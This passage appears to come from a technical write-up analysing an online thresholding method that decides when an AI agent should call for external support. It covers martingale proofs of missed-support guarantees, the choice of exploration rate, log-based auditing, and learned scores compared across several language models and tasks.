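$$B=M-\bar M=\sum_t g_tb_t(p_t-a_t),$$
whose terms also average zero.
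5. **Freedman's inequality limits both.** A step of $A$ is at most $1/\mu$ in size. Its variance is at most $1/\mu$ on a beneficial round and 0 on any other, so the variances add up to at most $N/\mu$. For $B$, the corresponding limits are 1 and $N$. Each martingale can stray in two directions, so the proof gives each of the four possibilities a failure probability of $\delta/4$. The limits are then
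$$A\le\sqrt{\frac{2N\ell}{\mu}}+\frac{2\ell}{3\mu},\qquad B\le\sqrt{2N\ell}+\frac{2\ell}{3}.$$

Steps 2 to 4 combine into

$$M-\alpha N=\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta}+A+B.$$

Since $\mu<1$, the limit on $B$ is no larger than the limit on $A$. Doubling the latter and dividing by $N$ gives the theorem.

The published proof has 1/3 instead of 2/3 in front of the last term of each limit in step 5. Both constants are valid. The 1/3 follows from a sharper form of Freedman's inequality, which Tropp also proves, while *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026) uses the simpler form with 2/3. Kiyani and colleagues round their result up, so the theorem has the same constant that 2/3 would give.

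The $1/\sqrt{\mu N}$ rate is probably unavoidable, though the constant in front of it may not be. Qiao and colleagues prove a matching limit for their own problem. With at least four actions, no method that regularly gives informative ranges can guarantee an expected error of smaller order than $1/\sqrt{\mu T}$, where $\mu$ is the lowest probability of any action.

### Merging the two chance terms

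The theorem's margin is wider than it needs to be, because the proof lets both martingales have bad luck separately although the same coin drives them. The following improvement is new analysis, not part of the published proof. On a beneficial round below the threshold, $A$ changes by $(1-\mu-\alpha)(1-a_t/\mu)$ and $B$ by $\mu(1-a_t/\mu)$. Together they change by

$$(1-\alpha)\Big(1-\frac{a_t}{\mu}\Big).$$

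With a target and an exploration rate of 10%, a miss adds 0.9 to this combined total and a find subtracts 8.1. The total only threatens the guarantee when it is too high, and Freedman's inequality needs a ceiling on upward steps alone. That ceiling is now 1 instead of $1/\mu$. Applying the inequality once, in one direction, gives

$$\frac MN\le\alpha+\frac{1+\eta/\mu}{\eta N}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\mu N}}+\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{3N}.$$

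At 95% confidence, the square-root term is about 2.4 times smaller than in the published theorem, so an operator could reach the same margin with roughly a sixth as many beneficial cases.

### When the stream reacts to the tosses

Freedman's inequality requires a variance bound $\sigma^2$ fixed before the run, and the proof uses $N/\mu$ as that bound. This works on an oblivious stream, where the coin tosses cannot affect $N$. On an adaptive stream, the tosses can affect $N$, so the bound is random and the inequality does not apply as stated.

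A bound that holds 95% of the time for each fixed value of $N$ can fail more often when bad luck helps determine $N$. Suppose a clinic sends the assistant difficult patients until its missed-support rate happens to be unusually high, then sends only easy patients whom the tests would never help. No further beneficial case arrives, so the rate stays at its peak until the end of the run. Staff might do this unintentionally if they lose faith in the assistant after a bad week.

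We can close the gap by proving the bound for every possible count at once. This repair is again new analysis rather than a result by Kiyani and colleagues. For each whole number $n$ from 1 to $T$, we apply Freedman's inequality to the combined total with $\sigma^2=n/\mu$ and a failure probability of $\delta/T$. The probability that any of these $T$ bounds fails is at most $\delta$, so the bound for the actual value of $N$ holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

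Freedman's inequality gives this result without conditioning on $N=n$, because it bounds the probability that the total is large and the variance is small at the same time. Conditioning would be wrong because, on an adaptive stream, the final count gives information about the tosses, so the steps would no longer average zero. *Near-Optimal Space and Time Cut Sparsification in Turnstile Streams* (2026) points out that the inequality bounds this joint probability and uses it for the same purpose, with a variance limit that holds only some of the time.

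The price is that $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log(T/\delta)$:

$$\frac MN\le\alpha+\frac{1+\eta/\mu}{\eta N}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(T/\delta)}{\mu N}}+\frac{2\log(T/\delta)}{3N}.$$

For 10,000 rounds at 95% confidence, the logarithm grows from 3.0 to 12.2, which doubles the square-root term. That is still narrower than the published margin, which had plenty of slack. Comparing the two formulas term by term shows that the repaired bound is at least as tight whenever

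$$T\le\frac{256}{\delta^3}$$

and the exploration rate is at most 50%. At 95% confidence, this allows runs of up to 2,048,000 rounds. Within these limits, the theorem of Kiyani and colleagues is therefore true for adaptive streams exactly as they state it, although their proof does not establish this.

The repaired bound holds simultaneously at every round up to $T$, because Freedman's inequality covers all times $k$ at once and the thresholds telescope at every round. The original theorem guarantees the margin only at one round chosen in advance. With the repaired bound, an operator can check the margin every day, or stop the run early because of what has happened so far, without invalidating the guarantee.

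For much longer runs, grouping the counts into ranges that double in size (1, 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 8, and so on) gives a tighter bound than treating each count separately. A million rounds need only 21 ranges, so the failure probability is split 21 ways instead of a million. This split adds a term of order $\log\log T$ to the bound, which hardly grows with $T$, but the variance limit within a range can be up to twice as large as necessary. *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2011) handles a random variance in this way, and *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) does so for a system that chooses among options whose rewards change over time.

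The same gap exists in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, where it matters more because the paper allows the stream to depend on past outcomes. Its proof also puts a random count into Freedman's inequality, and the same union over counts would repair it but add the extra logarithm. Qiao and colleagues also allow the stream to depend on past outcomes, but they avoid the problem because they divide errors by the total number of rounds, which is fixed, so their variance limit is fixed too. The problem arises only because the system's own behaviour can influence the denominator of the missed-support rate.

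Two conditions still apply when the stream is adaptive. First, each coin toss must be fresh, so that nothing about the current case, including whether support would help, depends on how the coin will land. A system that derived its "random" choices from the patient's record number would violate this condition if the numbers were related to the illness. Second, the bound applies only to the cases that actually arrive. If missed diagnoses bring sicker patients back a month later, those patients are counted like any others, but the theorem does not compare them with the patients a more cautious assistant would have seen. Qiao and colleagues state the same limit for their method. It can be used to determine what another action would have led to in the current round, but not how a different series of actions would have changed later rounds.

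## Setting the exploration rate and auditing the result

How tightly random exploration controls the missed-support rate depends on the number of beneficial rounds $N$, the exploration rate and the step size. With an exploration rate of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the theorem of Kiyani and colleagues allows the rate to exceed its target by

$$\frac{40}{N}+\sqrt{\frac{351}{N}}+\frac{58}{N}.$$

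After 1,000 beneficial rounds the margin is $0.04+0.59+0.06=0.69$, so a system with a 10% target could miss 79% of the beneficial cases without contradicting the theorem. A system that ignored its score and only asked at random would miss 90%. The margin falls to 20 percentage points after 10,000 beneficial rounds and to 6 after 100,000.

Beneficial rounds can take a long time to accumulate. In the tests by Kiyani and colleagues, the share of rounds on which support helped ranged from 4.2% (Gemini-2.5-Flash on maths) to 61.4% (GPT-4o-mini on household plans). Collecting 10,000 beneficial rounds takes about 16,000 rounds at the higher rate and 238,000 at the lower, which would take a clinic with 100 patients a day six and a half years.

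### How far a typical run strays

Most runs stay much closer to the target than the theorem requires. Once the threshold has settled, almost all the luck comes from beneficial rounds below it. With a target and an exploration rate of 10%, the merged proof gave steps of +0.9 for a miss and −8.1 for a find. The variance of one such step is

$$0.9\times0.9^2+0.1\times8.1^2=7.29.$$

About 111 of every 1,000 beneficial rounds lie below the settled threshold, so the total variance is about 810 and the standard deviation about 28 misses, or 2.8 percentage points. In general, the typical deviation is

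$$(1-\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\mu N}}.$$

The missed-support rate cannot be much steadier than this, because random calls reveal only about 11 of the 1,000 beneficial cases, and nothing else keeps the threshold from rising. The threshold's final position matters less, since ending 0.2 away from its starting value shifts the rate by 0.4 points.

If the chance error were normally distributed, 95% of runs would exceed the target by less than 4.7 points. The square-root term in the theorem is 59 points, almost 13 times as large. Most of the difference arises because the proof assumes a variance of $1/\mu=10$ for every beneficial round, although rounds above the threshold have no chance error and the actual average is 0.81. This makes the margin 3.5 times too wide. The proof also counts the chance error from the same coin twice, which doubles the margin. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from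 splitting the failure probability four ways and from the looseness of Freedman's inequality.

A sharper bound is possible because the threshold update limits how many beneficial rounds can fall below the threshold. The following argument is new analysis. Let $S$ be the combined total from the merged proof, which measures the excess misses due to luck. When $S$ first reaches some level $z$, the telescoping sum implies that its accumulated variance is at most

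$$\sigma^2=\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\mu}\Big(\alpha N+\frac1\eta+\frac1\mu+1+z\Big).$$

Freedman's inequality then applies with this $\sigma^2$ instead of $N/\mu$. Choose the positive $z$ that solves $z^2=2\log(1/\delta)\,(\sigma^2+z/3)$. On an oblivious stream, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac MN\le\alpha+\frac1N\Big(\frac1\eta+\frac1\mu+z\Big).$$

The table compares the margins in percentage points for a target and an exploration rate of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence.

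| Beneficial rounds | Total rounds at the measured frequencies | Published theorem | Merged bound | Sharper bound | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,600 to 24,000 | 69 | 28 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 16,000 to 238,000 | 20 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 163,000 to 2.4 million | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

On an adaptive stream, $\log(T/\delta)$ again replaces $\log(1/\delta)$. For a run of 50,000 rounds with 10,000 beneficial ones, this widens the sharper margin from 2.8 to 6.4 points.

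### What exploration costs

The number of random calls is about $\mu$ times the number of rounds below the threshold. The net increase in calls is smaller, because the threshold settles a little higher. The next table uses the earlier example with four types of case, where reaching a 10% target with a perfect score and no exploration takes 500 calls per 1,000 cases.

| Exploration rate | Calls above the threshold | Random calls | Total calls | Typical deviation after 1,000 beneficial rounds |
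|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 489 | 26 | 515 | 4.0 points |
| 10% | 478 | 52 | 530 | 2.8 points |
| 30% | 414 | 176 | 590 | 1.6 points |
| 60% | 275 | 435 | 710 | 1.2 points |
| 70% | 233 | 537 | 770 | 1.1 points |

Raising the rate from 5% to 10% is worthwhile here because it removes almost a third of the typical deviation and takes only 15 more calls per 1,000 cases. Raising it from 60% to 70% takes 60 more calls and hardly reduces the deviation.

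Kiyani and colleagues tried the same five exploration rates on the diagnostic task, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant and a score that combines the model's stated confidence with a learned correction. At high exploration rates, the missed-support rate approached its target faster and more smoothly, and the system called support more often. They plot the curves without listing final values, so it is hard to say how much each increase in the exploration rate helped.

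The comparison also changes the size of the threshold's drops along with the exploration rate. Kiyani and colleagues kept the step size $\eta$ at 0.015, but the drop after a random find is $\eta(1-\mu-\alpha)/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the exploration rate and $\alpha$ is the target. If the target was the model's own missed-support rate of 27.6%, as in their main experiments, one find lowered the threshold by 0.20 at 5% exploration but by only 0.0005 at 70%. Some of the extra smoothness must come from these smaller drops. A fairer test would adjust the step size to keep the drop constant.

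No score could have made the two highest exploration rates, 60% and 70%, worthwhile. A system that explores at those rates asks on at least that share of rounds, whereas GPT-4o-mini reached the same missed-support rate unaided by asking on 54.0%. At 70%, the system is close to asking at random, which would require asking on 72.4% of rounds to reach the same missed-support rate.

The experiment used only one model, task and score, so it cannot show which exploration rate suits others. In their main runs, Kiyani and colleagues used rates from 5% to 40%, most often 10%. They ran a grid search on a separate stream and picked the settings with the lowest final support rate. That criterion favours low exploration rates because it ignores fluctuations in the missed-support rate. They report that a wide range of settings gave similar results.

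### Choosing a rate

An operator can work out a suitable range from a support budget, a target and an expected run length.

1. Run a pilot with support on every round. It gives the share of rounds on which support helps and the share $u$ that the score would send to support at the target without exploration. Multiply the first share by the planned number of rounds to get $N$.
2. Choose the largest acceptable excess over the target, $m$. For about 95% of runs to stay within it, the exploration rate must be at least
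$$\frac{2.7\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^2}{N m^2}.$$
3. If the budget allows support on a share $b$ of rounds, keep the exploration rate at or below
$$\frac{b-u}{1-u}.$$
4. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no rate will do. The operator needs a larger budget, a looser target, a wider margin, a longer run or a better score.
5. Choose the largest drop $j$ that one find may cause, and set the step size to $\eta=j\mu/(1-\mu-\alpha)$.

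Suppose a run will have 50,000 rounds, support helps on 20% of them, the target rate of wrongly acting alone is 10%, and the acceptable excess is 2 percentage points. With 10,000 beneficial rounds, the minimum exploration rate is 5.5%. If the score would send half the rounds to support and the support budget is 55% of rounds, the maximum exploration rate is 10%. Choosing 10% and a largest drop of 0.1 gives a step size of 0.0125. On an oblivious stream, the sharper bound then limits the excess to 3.5 points, while the published theorem limits it to 20 points.

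The minimum in step 2 assumes the threshold has already settled, so it leaves out the initial adjustment. With this step size, a threshold that has to move 0.5 before settling adds 0.4 points to the final rate. A much smaller step would make that contribution significant, which is a reason not to make the drops as small as possible.

Longer runs need a lower exploration rate but more random calls in total. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that on each round either returns a set of possible labels or queries the true label, but not both. It recommends querying on a share $T^{-1/3}$ of $T$ rounds, which is 10% of 1,000 rounds (100 queries) but 1% of a million rounds (10,000 queries). This rate balances the burden of querying, which is proportional to the query rate $\varepsilon$, against the error from having few queries, which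 is of order $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$. The same reasoning applies to missed support if the operator considers an extra point of support rate about as bad as an extra point of missed support.

The probability of exploring can vary below the threshold. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) report that in a simulated recommendation system with 10,000 items, 1,000 observations concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 spread evenly. When an option's chance of success is known, they make the probability of trying it proportional to the square root of that chance, other things being equal.

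For missed support, this means exploring twice as often where the chance of benefit is four times as high. In the four-type example, this would reduce the error in the estimated number of misses by only about 6%, because the chances of benefit below the threshold are too similar. The gain also depends on knowing those chances. Douglas and colleagues find that exploring at a uniform rate is the safest choice when nothing is known, and Skalse and colleagues prove that adapting the query rate cannot improve their worst-case guarantee. A constant rate is therefore a sensible default. An operator who varies it must use each round's actual exploration probability in the threshold update.

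### Estimating the achieved rate

After the run, the operator can estimate how many beneficial cases there were and how many the system missed. Weighting each useful call by $1/p_t$, as in the threshold update, gives the number of beneficial rounds, and on average the system acted alone on a share $1-p_t$ of these. The estimates are therefore

$$\hat N=\sum_t\frac{a_t g_t}{p_t},\qquad \hat M=\sum_t\frac{a_t g_t(1-p_t)}{p_t},$$

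and the estimated missed-support rate is $\hat M/\hat N$. This is the weighting that Horvitz and Thompson proposed for surveys in 1952, according to *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008). Each sum is right on average, though their ratio can be slightly off in small samples.

Suppose the log contains 180 useful calls above the threshold. Of the 8,000 rounds below it, the system explored 800 at random and found three where support helped. The estimates are $\hat N=180+3/0.1=210$ and $\hat M=3\times0.9/0.1=27$, so the estimated missed-support rate is $27/210$, or about 13%.

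Only three observations support the figure of 27, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the number of beneficial rounds among the 8,000 is 7 to 84. Seven is the smallest number that gives at least a 2.5% chance of finding three or more in a random sample of 800, and 84 is the largest that gives at least a 2.5% chance of finding three or fewer. Subtracting the three that the random calls caught leaves 4 to 81 misses, so the missed-support rate is between $4/187=2\%$ and $81/264=31\%$.

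The calculation inverts the exact probabilities of sampling without replacement, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) do in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. They study how many relevant documents a filter leaves out when it selects documents for human review. With so few finds, the usual shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors works poorly, giving a range of −5 to 59 misses here. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that intervals from such normal approximations often have less than their stated chance of containing the true recall (the share of relevant documents retrieved).

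Useful calls above the threshold cannot narrow this interval. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from above a cut-off can never rule out that every item below it is relevant. The find rate below the threshold can also mislead. Three finds in 800 calls is less than 0.4%, but the 27 estimated misses are substantial compared with the 210 beneficial cases.

Even if an audit finds no misses, it may not show that the missed-support rate is low enough. If the 800 random calls had found none, the approximate rule of three would put the benefit rate below the threshold at no more than $3/800$ with 95% confidence, or 30 of the 8,000 rounds. The exact limit is 28 rounds, which still allows a missed-support rate of 13%. Showing that the missed-support rate was at most 10% would take about 1,060 random calls with no misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that when there are no misses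 to find, no valid method can do much better than simple random sampling, however it picks the cases.

### Why the run's own log is not an independent check

The interval above would be exact if the threshold had stayed fixed. In SOS, however, each find lowers the threshold and so changes which later rounds fall below it. This also has a less obvious consequence for the estimate itself, which is again new analysis. Adding up the threshold updates gives

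$$\hat M-\alpha\hat N=\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta}.$$

The gap between the estimated rate and the target therefore equals the distance the threshold has moved, divided by $\eta\hat N$. In the example, with a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, the difference is $27-21=6$, so the threshold must have ended $0.05\times 6=0.30$ below its start. Because the threshold stays within a fixed range, the estimate ends up close to the target in any long run, even if the actual rate does not.

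Suppose the coin tosses happen to skip many beneficial cases. The threshold rises too far and the system misses more beneficial cases than it should, but the log contains few of these cases, so the estimated rate stays near 10%. This estimate is weak evidence of success because it mostly shows that the update ran as designed.

An independent audit needs outcomes that were not used to set the threshold. The simplest way to get them is to sample rounds on which the system acted alone and call support on them after the run. By then every threshold is fixed, so the exact interval applies. This works when support is a database query on a stored table or a reviewer checking old drafts, but not when it is a laboratory test on a patient whose condition has since changed. In that case, the operator can set aside some random calls during the run for auditing and keep their results out of the threshold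 update and any retraining of the score.

Suppose the operator audits 2,400 of the 7,200 rounds that the system handled alone and finds nine where support would have helped. The estimate is again 27 misses, but the 95% interval is now 15 to 46. Together with the 183 beneficial cases the system caught, this puts the missed-support rate between 8% and 20%. The audit took three times as many calls as the original exploration, and the result is still compatible with both a 10% and a 20% target. If the audit must distinguish between such targets, the support budget needs to cover its calls from the start.

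### What to log

These calculations need the following for every round:

- the input as it was at decision time, and the system's own draft
- the score, the threshold and the probability of asking
- the result of the coin toss, and whether the system actually called support
- the supported output and the benefit indicator, if it did
- the versions of the scoring model and of the definition of benefit

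The probability is the easiest entry to get wrong. If a second filter cancels half of the random calls, each find represents 20 beneficial rounds instead of 10. The three finds in the example would then imply 57 misses among 240 beneficial cases, a miss rate of 24% instead of 13%.

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, report that editors at MSN, Microsoft's news site, sometimes lock a story in place. This can override the recommendation system's choice, and typical logs keep only the override. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) warns against logging a reference to a database entry that is later updated, because the log then no longer shows what the system saw when it made the decision. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends a separate channel for records of decisions, since a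 developer who changes an ordinary diagnostic log may not realise that a statistical estimate depends on it.

With a complete log, the operator can also test other thresholds without a new run. Agarwal and colleagues use weighted records to estimate how undeployed policies would have performed. Suppose the threshold in the example was 0.40 and the three finds had scores of 0.12, 0.31 and 0.38. Only the first score is below 0.30, so with that threshold the estimate falls from 27 misses to 9. The new estimate rests on one find instead of three, so it is a reason to try the lower threshold but doesn't prove that it works.

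### Warning signs

Some faults show up in the log long before there are enough finds for a useful interval. The examples assume that the target and the exploration rate are both 10% and that the step size is 0.05.

- **The threshold stays at or below 0.** The system asks about everything. Beneficial cases may be getting scores near 0, or their true scores may be missing and a default of 0 may have taken their place. The missed-support rate looks excellent while the support rate is 100%.
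- **The threshold stays near or above 1.** The system asks almost only at random. This is normal for a while after many useful calls, but if it lasts, either beneficial cases have become rare or the random calls are not happening.
- **The threshold never moves.** No call has recorded a benefit. Support may really be useless, but the code that computes the benefit indicator may also be broken.
- **Useful calls continue without a random find.** Each useful call above the threshold raises it by 0.005, and it can never fall to −0.4 or below. More than 280 such calls in a row without a find are therefore impossible if the update works.
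- **The share of random calls is wrong.** Among 8,000 rounds below the threshold, the system should explore about 800, give or take 54. A count of 700 suggests that something is blocking calls.
- **The threshold jumps by an unexpected amount.** The only possible changes are a drop of 0.40 and a rise of 0.005. Anything else means that the code, the settings and the log disagree. Several correct drops in quick succession suggest that beneficial cases have started to get lower scores.

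The equation that links the estimates to the threshold's movement is a good daily test. It holds exactly on every run, so a difference between the two sides larger than rounding error means that records are missing or a probability is wrong. The test cannot detect a canceled call logged as tails, because the update and the estimate then use the same wrong probability. The share of random calls can reveal that fault.

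## Improving the score so that support is called less often

The threshold update keeps the missed-support rate near its target with any score, so a better score pays off in fewer calls. Let $\pi$ be the share of rounds on which support would help, and $f$ the share of the other rounds, the unhelpful ones, that score at or above the threshold. Once the threshold has settled, the support rate is

$$\pi(1-\alpha)+(1-\pi)\,\big[f+\mu(1-f)\big].$$

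The target fixes the first term, which counts the useful calls, so the score affects only $f$. The table compares three scores for a target and an exploration rate of 10%, when support would help on 200 of every 1,000 rounds.

| Score | Unhelpful rounds above the threshold | Useful calls | Needless calls | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to benefit | 89% | 180 | 720 | 90% |
| Fairly good | 30% | 180 | 296 | 48% |
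| Perfect | 0% | 180 | 80 | 26% |

The 80 needless calls that remain with a perfect score are random exploration.

In the long run, only the order of the scores matters. If an operator squared every score, the threshold would settle at the square of its old value and the system would ask about the same cases. The score therefore doesn't have to be an accurate probability, although its scale affects how far the threshold has to move after a shift.

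### Three kinds of score

Kiyani and colleagues tested three designs for the score. The simplest uses the model's own stated confidence that support would lead it to a better answer. The score is $s(x)=\hat g(x)$, where $\hat g(x)$ is the confidence the model states for case $x$, so only the threshold is left to learn.

The representation score ignores what the model states. It starts from an embedding $\phi(x)$, a list of numbers that represents the text of the case, with similar lists for similar texts. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, squeezed between 0 and 1:

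$$s_\theta(x)=\sigma\big(\theta^\top\phi(x)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the weights $\theta$ change during the run. Researchers call such a predictor a linear probe. Kiyani and colleagues took embeddings from two separate text encoders, the small MiniLM and Google's gemini-embedding-2. For Qwen-2.5-7B, whose internals are open, they also used the hidden state, the model's internal activations at the end of the input.

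The anchored score combines the two:

$$s_\theta(x)=\sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}\hat g(x)+\theta^\top\phi(x)\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the model puts the chance that support would help at 20%, which has a logit of −1.39. A learned correction of +1.5 for this kind of case raises the score to 0.53, while a correction of zero leaves it at 0.20. A stated confidence of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit that no correction can change, so the code should clip such values.

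### Learning from each call

After each call, the system compares the score with the observed benefit and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\gamma\,\frac{a_t}{p_t}\,\nabla_\theta\big(s_\theta(x_t)-g_t\big)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is a separate step size for the score. As in the threshold update, dividing by $p_t$ makes up for the low-scoring cases that the system rarely asks about.

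This formula comes from the running text of the paper by Kiyani and colleagues. Their algorithm box has $g_t/p_t$ in place of $a_t/p_t$, which is almost certainly a slip, and anyone who copies the box will get a worse score. With $g_t$ in front, the update is zero whenever a call turns out not to help. To see the effect, take a case with a probability $v$ of benefit. Its expected squared error is

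$$v(1-s)^2+(1-v)s^2,$$

which is lowest at $s=v$, the value that the ideal threshold rule needs. The version in the box keeps only $v(1-s)^2$. That is lowest at $s=1$ for every case with any chance of benefit, so the learning pulls a 2% case and an 80% case towards the same score.

The next table shows examples of single updates with $\gamma=2$ (the most common setting in the experiments), an exploration rate of 10% and an embedding of length 1.

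| Score before | Why the system asked | Did support help? | New score, formula in the text | New score, formula in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Above the threshold | No | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | Above the threshold | Yes | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | Random call | No | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | Random call | Yes | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The threshold guarantee holds for both formulas. The experiments probably used the formula in the text, because Kiyani and colleagues' histograms of Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores show unhelpful cases moving towards low values, and the formula in the box would rarely move them that way.

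In the last row of the table, a single random find raises the score of its case from 0.20 to 0.98. It also raises the scores of similar cases, so a burst of needless calls may follow. An operator can limit the weight $1/p_t$ in the score update without losing the guarantee, as long as the threshold update keeps the full weight.

Extreme scores have the opposite problem, because the gradient contains the factor $s(1-s)$, which is close to zero when the score $s$ is near 0 or 1. After a needless call on a case that scores 0.99, the update leaves the score at 0.99 to two decimal places. Logarithmic loss, the usual choice for a probe of this form, lacks this factor and would lower the score to 0.93 with the same step size. The difference matters most for anchored scores, because a wrongly certain model gives the probe an extreme starting point.

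### How well the agents chose for themselves

Kiyani and colleagues compared these scores with the agents' own decisions on four tasks. DDXPlus (diagnosis) and VirtualHome (household plans) work as described earlier. In WikiSQL, the agent answers questions about a table and can run SQL queries as support. In MATH, it solves competition problems from the two hardest levels and can get hints from a DeepSeek model.

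In the baseline, the agent drafts an answer and then decides whether to ask for support. For comparison, the table adds two support rates to the published figures: the rate needed to get the same missed-support rate by calling support at random, and the rate for a system with advance knowledge of which calls will help.

| Agent | Task | Support would help | Agent missed | Agent asked | Coin flip | Perfect foresight |
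|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | DDXPlus | 10.6% | 70.8% | 23.4% | 29.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | WikiSQL | 24.0% | 10.8% | 76.4% | 89.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | VirtualHome | 41.6% | 57.7% | 42.4% | 42.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 16.8% | 71.4% | 28.4% | 28.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | DDXPlus | 34.1% | 52.8% | 47.1% | 47.2% | 16.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | WikiSQL | 19.0% | 42.5% | 45.7% | 57.5% | 10.9% |
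| Gemini-2.5-Flash | VirtualHome | 51.4% | 34.2% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | MATH | 4.2% | 14.3% | 65.4% | 85.7% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | DDXPlus | 20.3% | 27.6% | 54.0% | 72.4% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | WikiSQL | 16.7% | 63.3% | 30.0% | 36.7% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | VirtualHome | 61.4% | 46.3% | 48.6% | 53.7% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MATH | 13.0% | 36.9% | 53.4% | 63.1% | 8.2% |

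The agents did no better than the coin on three of the twelve pairs. The same agent can choose well on one task and badly on another, as Gemini-2.5-Flash did on maths and diagnoses. The agents made between 1.5 and 18 times as many calls for support as they would have needed with perfect foresight. No real score could close that gap completely, because whether support helps is partly luck, but there was plenty of room for improvement.

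### What the learned scores achieved

For each pair, Kiyani and colleagues set the target to the agent's own missed-support rate and ran SOS with every score. The missed-support rate approached the target on all twelve pairs, so the support rates are roughly comparable. Representation scores led to fewer calls than the agent's own decisions on all twelve pairs, and anchored scores did so on eleven. Raw confidence gave inconsistent results. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it led to fewer calls than the agent's own decisions on household plans but far more on table questions. Kiyani and colleagues plot the support rates but don't list the values, so the sizes of these differences are less clear than their directions.

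Some of the wins were easy because the agent's own choices were no better than chance, so any score with a little information would beat them. The wins on maths with Gemini-2.5-Flash and on diagnoses with GPT-4o-mini are more impressive, because the agent's choices there were about 20 and 18 points better than chance, respectively.

It is less clear when anchoring helps. Kiyani and colleagues argue that it does when the stated confidence is informative, and their example is Gemini-2.5-Flash on maths. But their histograms for that pair show helpful and unhelpful cases at similar confidence values, and they conclude that the raw signal carries almost no information there. An operator would do better to try both designs than to rely on this explanation. This doesn't require a second run, because the operator can use the weighted log to test other scores as well as other thresholds.

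The comparison is also somewhat uneven. The main results show the best embedding for each pair, and the researchers picked settings by the final support rate, which can favour runs that end slightly above their target. The exploration rate also differed between scores. For raw confidence, it was 30% with Gemini-2.5-Flash on table questions and 40% with GPT-4o-mini on maths, while the scores built on gemini-embedding-2 used 10% on both. The higher rates put raw confidence at a disadvantage, because the support rate cannot fall below the exploration rate.

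### What the score needs to see

A score that uses only the input would let the system skip the draft on many rounds. Kiyani and colleagues tested this on diagnoses with Gemini-2.5-Flash and an anchored score. They embedded the patient's description, the model's reasoning or the draft diagnosis, alone or in combination. The description alone did as well as any combination, and only the draft diagnosis alone did clearly worse. However, anchored scores would avoid fewer drafts than this result suggests, because the published maths prompt obtains the stated confidence together with the draft.

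Diagnosis may be a favourable case, since the first symptoms indicate a lot about how hard the patient will be to diagnose. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the planted gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description and the option to ask. A score computed before the work starts would probably not reflect many of those gaps. For long tasks, recomputing the score as the agent learns more and treating each decision point as a round makes more sense.

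### Strict targets

The targets in these experiments were the agents' own missed-support rates, which ranged from 10.8% to 71.4%, with half above 44%. Few operators would accept such rates, and a score that reduces support calls at a loose target can reduce them much less at a strict one.

Suppose support would help on 20% of rounds, and a score puts a random beneficial case above a random unhelpful one 76% of the time. (The calculation assumes bell-shaped scores of equal spread, with means one standard deviation apart, and no exploration.)

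| Missed-support target | Coin flip | With the score | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 23% | 55% |
| 25% | 75% | 45% | 40% |
| 10% | 90% | 67% | 26% |
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 18% |

At a 50% target, the system can skip the beneficial cases that are hard to recognise, but at 5% it has to catch nearly all of them, even though the score ranks them among the unhelpful cases. An operator with a strict target should therefore judge a score by the beneficial cases it ranks lowest, because a good average accuracy can hide poor rankings for those cases.

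### Newer agents

Newer agents are better at asking. On Trinh and colleagues' ranking for HiL-Bench, GPT-5.4 scores 9.67. As of early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.33. The score appears to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Since an agent can hardly solve these tasks without asking about every gap, the leaders must be finding most of them. However, the ranking does not penalise needless questions, and allowing three attempts hides some misses, so it gives neither a missed-support rate nor a support rate.

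Part of this skill can be trained. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking precise and complete questions, and it improved on both measures, including in a domain where it had not trained. Such training works well with an external threshold because a better agent supplies a better starting score.

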